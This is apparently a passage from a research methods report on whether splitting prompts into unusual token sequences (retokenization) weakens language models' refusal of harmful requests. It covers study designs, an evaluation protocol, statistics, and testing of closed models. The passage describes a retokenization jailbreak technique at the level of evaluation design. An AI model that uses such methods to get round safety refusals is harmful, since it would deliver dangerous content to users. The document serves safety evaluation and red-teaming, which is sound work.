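None of these three studies measures refusal. Altıntaş and colleagues tested base models on multiple-choice questions and listed instruction-following as future work. Lopardo and colleagues tested grammar, language understanding, common sense, knowledge, spelling and text prediction. Meister tested text prediction, grammar, mathematics and code.

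To study refusal, researchers would have to turn such base models into assistants by fine-tuning all of them on the same conversations, including refusals of harmful requests. Each model would need the same chat template, with the template's markers added to the model's vocabulary as special tokens. The models would also have to be good enough to answer harmless requests, since a garbled reply to a harmful request reveals little about refusal.

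Each tokenizer would need more than one fine-tuning run. When Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo three times with the same method and different random seeds, the retokenization attack's success rate varied from 1% to 8%. A difference of a few points between two tokenizers could therefore be due to chance. Three runs for each of 14 tokenizers would make 42 runs, but fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining.

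This design could test whether fragmentation weakens refusal, which comparisons between languages leave open. Suppose researchers put refusals into the fine-tuning data in English only, then sent every model the same harmful requests in Farsi. All the models would receive the same translations, but some tokenizers would split the Farsi text into many more tokens than others. If the models with the highest fertility refused least, but answered harmless Farsi requests as well as the other models, that would be strong evidence that fragmentation weakens refusal.

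The base models would need to be trained on equal amounts of text. If they were trained on equal numbers of tokens instead, the models whose tokenizers fragment Farsi the most would also have seen the least Farsi text, and the experiment would have the same confound as the studies it was meant to improve on.

### A protocol for retokenizing requests

Retokenizing an existing model's input requires no training, but it tests only how that model handles unfamiliar token sequences. It does not show what the model would have learned with another tokenizer.

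The following protocol combines methods from the retokenization studies with controls for the problems they ran into.

1. Choose the harmful requests, and pair each with a harmless request of similar length and structure that has a checkable answer. Fix the template, the output limit and the judge in advance.
2. Run every request in canonical tokens. If the model's replies vary at random, repeat this run as often as the retokenized ones.
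3. For each request, draw k random tokenizations at each of several depths. Change only the user's message and leave the template canonical.
4. Decode every sequence and check that it gives exactly the original bytes.
5. Classify the replies to harmful requests as refusals, harmful answers or neither. Score the replies to harmless requests for correctness.
6. For each depth, report the mean, the flip rate and the worst of k, together with accuracy on the harmless requests.

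Evaluators should set depth in a separate step because a text has far more finely split tokenizations than coarse ones, so a program that samples all of them with equal probability will rarely produce a small change. They should also report the ratio of token counts, since ten extra tokens are a larger change to a short request than to a long one. For a request of 20 tokens, adding 2, 10, 20 and 40 tokens would test ratios of 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

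To define the three results, let n be the number of harmful requests. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to the j-th random tokenization of request i, and 0 otherwise. Let yᵢ₀ be the corresponding value for the canonical tokenization.

mean = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

flip rate = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢⱼ − yᵢ₀|

worst of k = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ yᵢⱼ

The mean is the attack success rate for a random tokenization at that depth. The flip rate also detects changes that cancel out in the mean. If 10% of the replies change from safe to harmful and another 10% change from harmful to safe, the mean stays the same but the flip rate is 20%. Some flips occur even when the tokens do not change, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Repeated runs with the canonical tokenization show how many of these flips to expect.

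If retokenization makes harmful answers more common but leaves accuracy on harmless requests unchanged, it has weakened refusal specifically. If accuracy also falls, the model may be misreading requests in general, and evaluators should check whether its non-refusals address the request.

Random tokenizations do not show what a determined attacker could achieve, because a search can find more damaging ones.

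### Why the number of samples matters

The worst of k depends heavily on k. If each tokenization of a request fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, this gives:

| Samples per request (k) | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

A paper that reports a 64% success rate without giving k could be describing a model that refuses 95% of the time.

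In practice, failures are not independent, because some requests are more vulnerable than others. With k = 20 and a mean failure rate of 5%, the worst-of-20 rate would also be 5% if the same 5% of requests failed under every tokenization and the rest never failed, but it would be 100% if every request failed under exactly one of its 20 tokenizations. Comparing the mean with the worst-of-k rate therefore shows whether failures are concentrated in a few requests or spread across many.

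Evaluators should compare the worst of k retokenized runs with the worst of k canonical runs, not with a single canonical run. Otherwise they would blame tokenization for failures that repetition alone produces. Repetition produced such failures in Llama 2 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Calculating uncertainty over requests

Single replies to 20 requests contain more information than 20 replies to one request, because results differ between texts. Wolf and colleagues applied 50 random series of splits to each of 16 sentences and measured how much harder a given continuation became to predict. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation, a general rise with depth for 36%, and the particular series of splits for only 21%.

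The error estimate should therefore treat requests, rather than replies, as the independent units. A bootstrap draws n requests at random with replacement from the original n, keeps all the replies to each one, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Keeping each request's canonical and retokenized replies together in every draw also gives an interval for the difference between the canonical and retokenized results.

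Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 4,000 retokenized prompts, made from 200 requests with 20 tokenizations each. The margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points if all 4,000 replies were independent, but 5.5 points if the 20 replies to each request always agreed.

The margins that Wolf and colleagues report for the untrained OLMo show the same problem. The attack's success rate had a margin of 6.7 points with one reply per request and 5.2 points with eight randomly sampled replies. Eight times as many replies reduced the margin by less than a quarter, so a team with a limited budget usually gains more from adding requests.

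The bootstrap fails if the model refuses everything, because resampling 200 refusals always gives a failure rate of zero. An exact calculation shows that 200 refusals out of 200 are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

### Adding up the probability of all tokenizations

Some tests score a fixed text by its probability instead of having the model write a reply, and in these the canonical tokenization directly affects the score. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, recommend using the marginal likelihood, P(x), the sum of the probabilities of all tokenizations of the text.

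They argue that a tokenizer is itself a crude model of language and can split words badly, especially in text unlike the data it was built from. A test that scores only the split the tokenizer chose therefore measures the tokenizer and the language model together. Summing the probabilities of all possible splits counts every way the model could have produced the text, so a single bad split matters less.

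A long text has too many tokenizations to add up their probabilities one by one, and the usual shortcut for such sums does not work because a language model's prediction depends on all the tokens before it. If every token had a fixed probability, a program could add up the probabilities of all the ways of splitting the first half of a text and reuse that total for the second half. With a language model, different ways of splitting the first half lead to different predictions for the second, so the program would have to follow each one separately.

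Researchers instead estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw K tokenizations, where Q(t) is the probability of drawing tokenization t, and calculate

P(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ P(tₖ) / Q(tₖ)

The sampler draws some tokenizations more often than others, and dividing by Q corrects for this. The table gives an example for "hugs" with invented probabilities.

| Tokenization | P(t) | Q(t) | P(t) / Q(t) |
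|---|---|---|---|
| hug·s | 0.0100 | 0.80 | 0.0125 |
| h·ug·s | 0.0004 | 0.15 | 0.0027 |
| h·u·g·s | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often the sampler draws each row, equals the true sum, 0.0105. The estimate becomes more precise as Q gets closer to the model's relative probabilities for the rows. If the two matched exactly, every ratio would be 0.0105 and one draw would be enough.

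Cao and Rimell sampled 128 tokenizations per document from the tokenizer's own probabilities. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Summing over tokenizations made almost no difference for news like the training data, but it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% for abstracts of scientific papers.

On German web text, however, simple sampling raised perplexity from 194.0 to 206.9. The increase must be an estimation error, because a text's probability summed over all its tokenizations cannot be lower than its probability under one of them. When the team always included the canonical tokenization in the sample, the estimate fell to 192.8.

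Chirkova and colleagues obtained a better Q by using the language model itself to select among the possible splits of each word. This also works with BPE, which assigns no probabilities to splits. They tested GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM with 30 draws per text. The gap between the sum and the canonical probability was usually below 0.5% of the log-likelihood. The exceptions included transcribed speeches with GPT-2 (2.0%), and Basque (1.3%) and Urdu (1.0%) with BLOOM.

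These results are closer to Cao and Rimell's than the percentages make them look, because a 1.9% fall in perplexity from 179.2 changes log-likelihood by only about 0.4%.

A gap this small can still matter when two texts have nearly equal scores, as in a choice between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply. For Basque, the gap is 0.0163 bits per character, or about 3.3 bits over 200 characters, which corresponds to a factor of almost ten in probability. Summing over tokenizations could reverse a close result if it raises one reply's probability more than the other's, which may happen when that reply contains more long, rare words. Summing does not correct for the length of the replies, which needs separate treatment.

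*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) found that much of the probability outside the canonical tokenization belongs to sequences almost identical to it. Adding only the probabilities of these sequences to that of the canonical one quickly gives a lower bound on the reply's total probability, and takes less computation than random sampling. If this changes which reply ranks first, the original result was too close to rely on.

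### Testing closed models

Evaluators of a closed model usually cannot choose its tokens. If the developer has published the tokenizer, as with GPT-4o, evaluators can still calculate which tokens the model receives. If the tokenizer is secret, they have to change the text and infer how the tokens changed.

Typing errors, extra spaces and unusual capitals change both the text and its tokens. To partly separate the two effects, evaluators could make random spelling changes to many requests, always altering the same number of characters, and count the tokens in each version. Some changes will add one token and others four. If the model refuses less often when the count rises more, fragmentation is a plausible cause. This evidence is only correlational, because an error that breaks up a common word may also make the word harder to recognize for other reasons. Harmless requests with the same kinds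 of errors would show how much the model still understands.

Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the tool's count as an estimate that may differ slightly from the real number and may include tokens the system adds. A difference of one token in a single request is therefore weak evidence, although a constant number of added tokens would cancel out when evaluators compare two versions. The tool returns only a total, so two versions with equal counts can still have different token boundaries.

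A change of tokenizer between model versions, such as the one Anthropic made with Claude Opus 4.7, provides another opportunity to study the effects of tokenization. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the new tokenizer produces 0% to 35% more tokens, depending on the type of content. Anyone can check this with Anthropic's token-counting tool, which uses the tokenizer of whichever model the user names. Six later models, from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Mythos 5.2, share the new tokenizer.

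Running the same safety test before and after a tokenizer change does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the model's training changes too. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is about as safe overall as Opus 4.6 but somewhat more likely to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. That comparison does not show whether the tokenizer contributed to the difference.

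Evaluators can learn more by grouping requests by how much their token counts changed. Suppose, in an invented example, that the refusal rate falls by six points for requests with 35% more tokens and by one point for requests whose count stayed the same. The five-point difference would suggest that the tokenizer played a part, unless the two groups also differ in topic or language. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which have the same tokenizer, would show how large such a difference can be without a tokenizer change. If the same groups differed by five points there too, the first result would be only weak evidence of a tokenizer effect.

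Hosted models also limit how precisely evaluators can control a test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the settings that control randomness, so evaluators need repeated runs to measure it. Evaluators also cannot write the beginning of the model's reply, which rules out some multiple-choice methods. The service runs safety classifiers, so a declined request is not always a refusal by the model itself. An optional setting passes declined requests to another model, and an evaluator who enabled it could record that model's answer by mistake.

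### What an evaluation report should record

Many problems in tokenization studies cannot be detected from the published prompt and score alone. Another team can find them only if the report gives enough detail to reconstruct what the model received and how much it could write.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer version | The exact file or release. For a closed model, the model's full name, the test date and the token counts of a few fixed sample texts |
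| Token IDs | The complete sequence for each prompt, including special tokens |
| Template | Its full text, with every space and line break, and whether it opens the assistant's turn |
| Normalization | Any changes to the text before tokenization, and the share of prompts that decode to exactly the original |
| Output limit | The number of tokens, whether it includes hidden reasoning, and the share of replies cut off in each language or condition |

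The token IDs are the most useful item to report, because readers can use them to spot a stray space, a missing marker or a retokenized prompt that software has silently re-encoded. A retokenization study should also report its depths, value of k and sampling method. A public list of tokenizations that defeated refusal would help attackers, so researchers can publish the IDs for the harmless requests and share the others privately with teams that want to check the result.

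Meister's evaluation software encodes and decodes each text, then reports two useful measures of normalization: how often the result is identical and what share of the characters changed. If a tokenizer replaces one character in every 100-character prompt, no prompt comes back identical, but the character error rate is only 1%. This pattern suggests a small, systematic change such as normalization. A high error rate would mean that the model received substantially different text.

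The output limit needs more care now that many models reason before they answer. With Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning counts towards the limit, so Anthropic warns that a low limit can end a reply before any text appears. Evaluators should count these empty replies separately, because they are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Limits can also become outdated when a tokenizer changes. If a new tokenizer needs 30% more tokens for the same text, a 512-token limit holds only as much text as 394 tokens did before.
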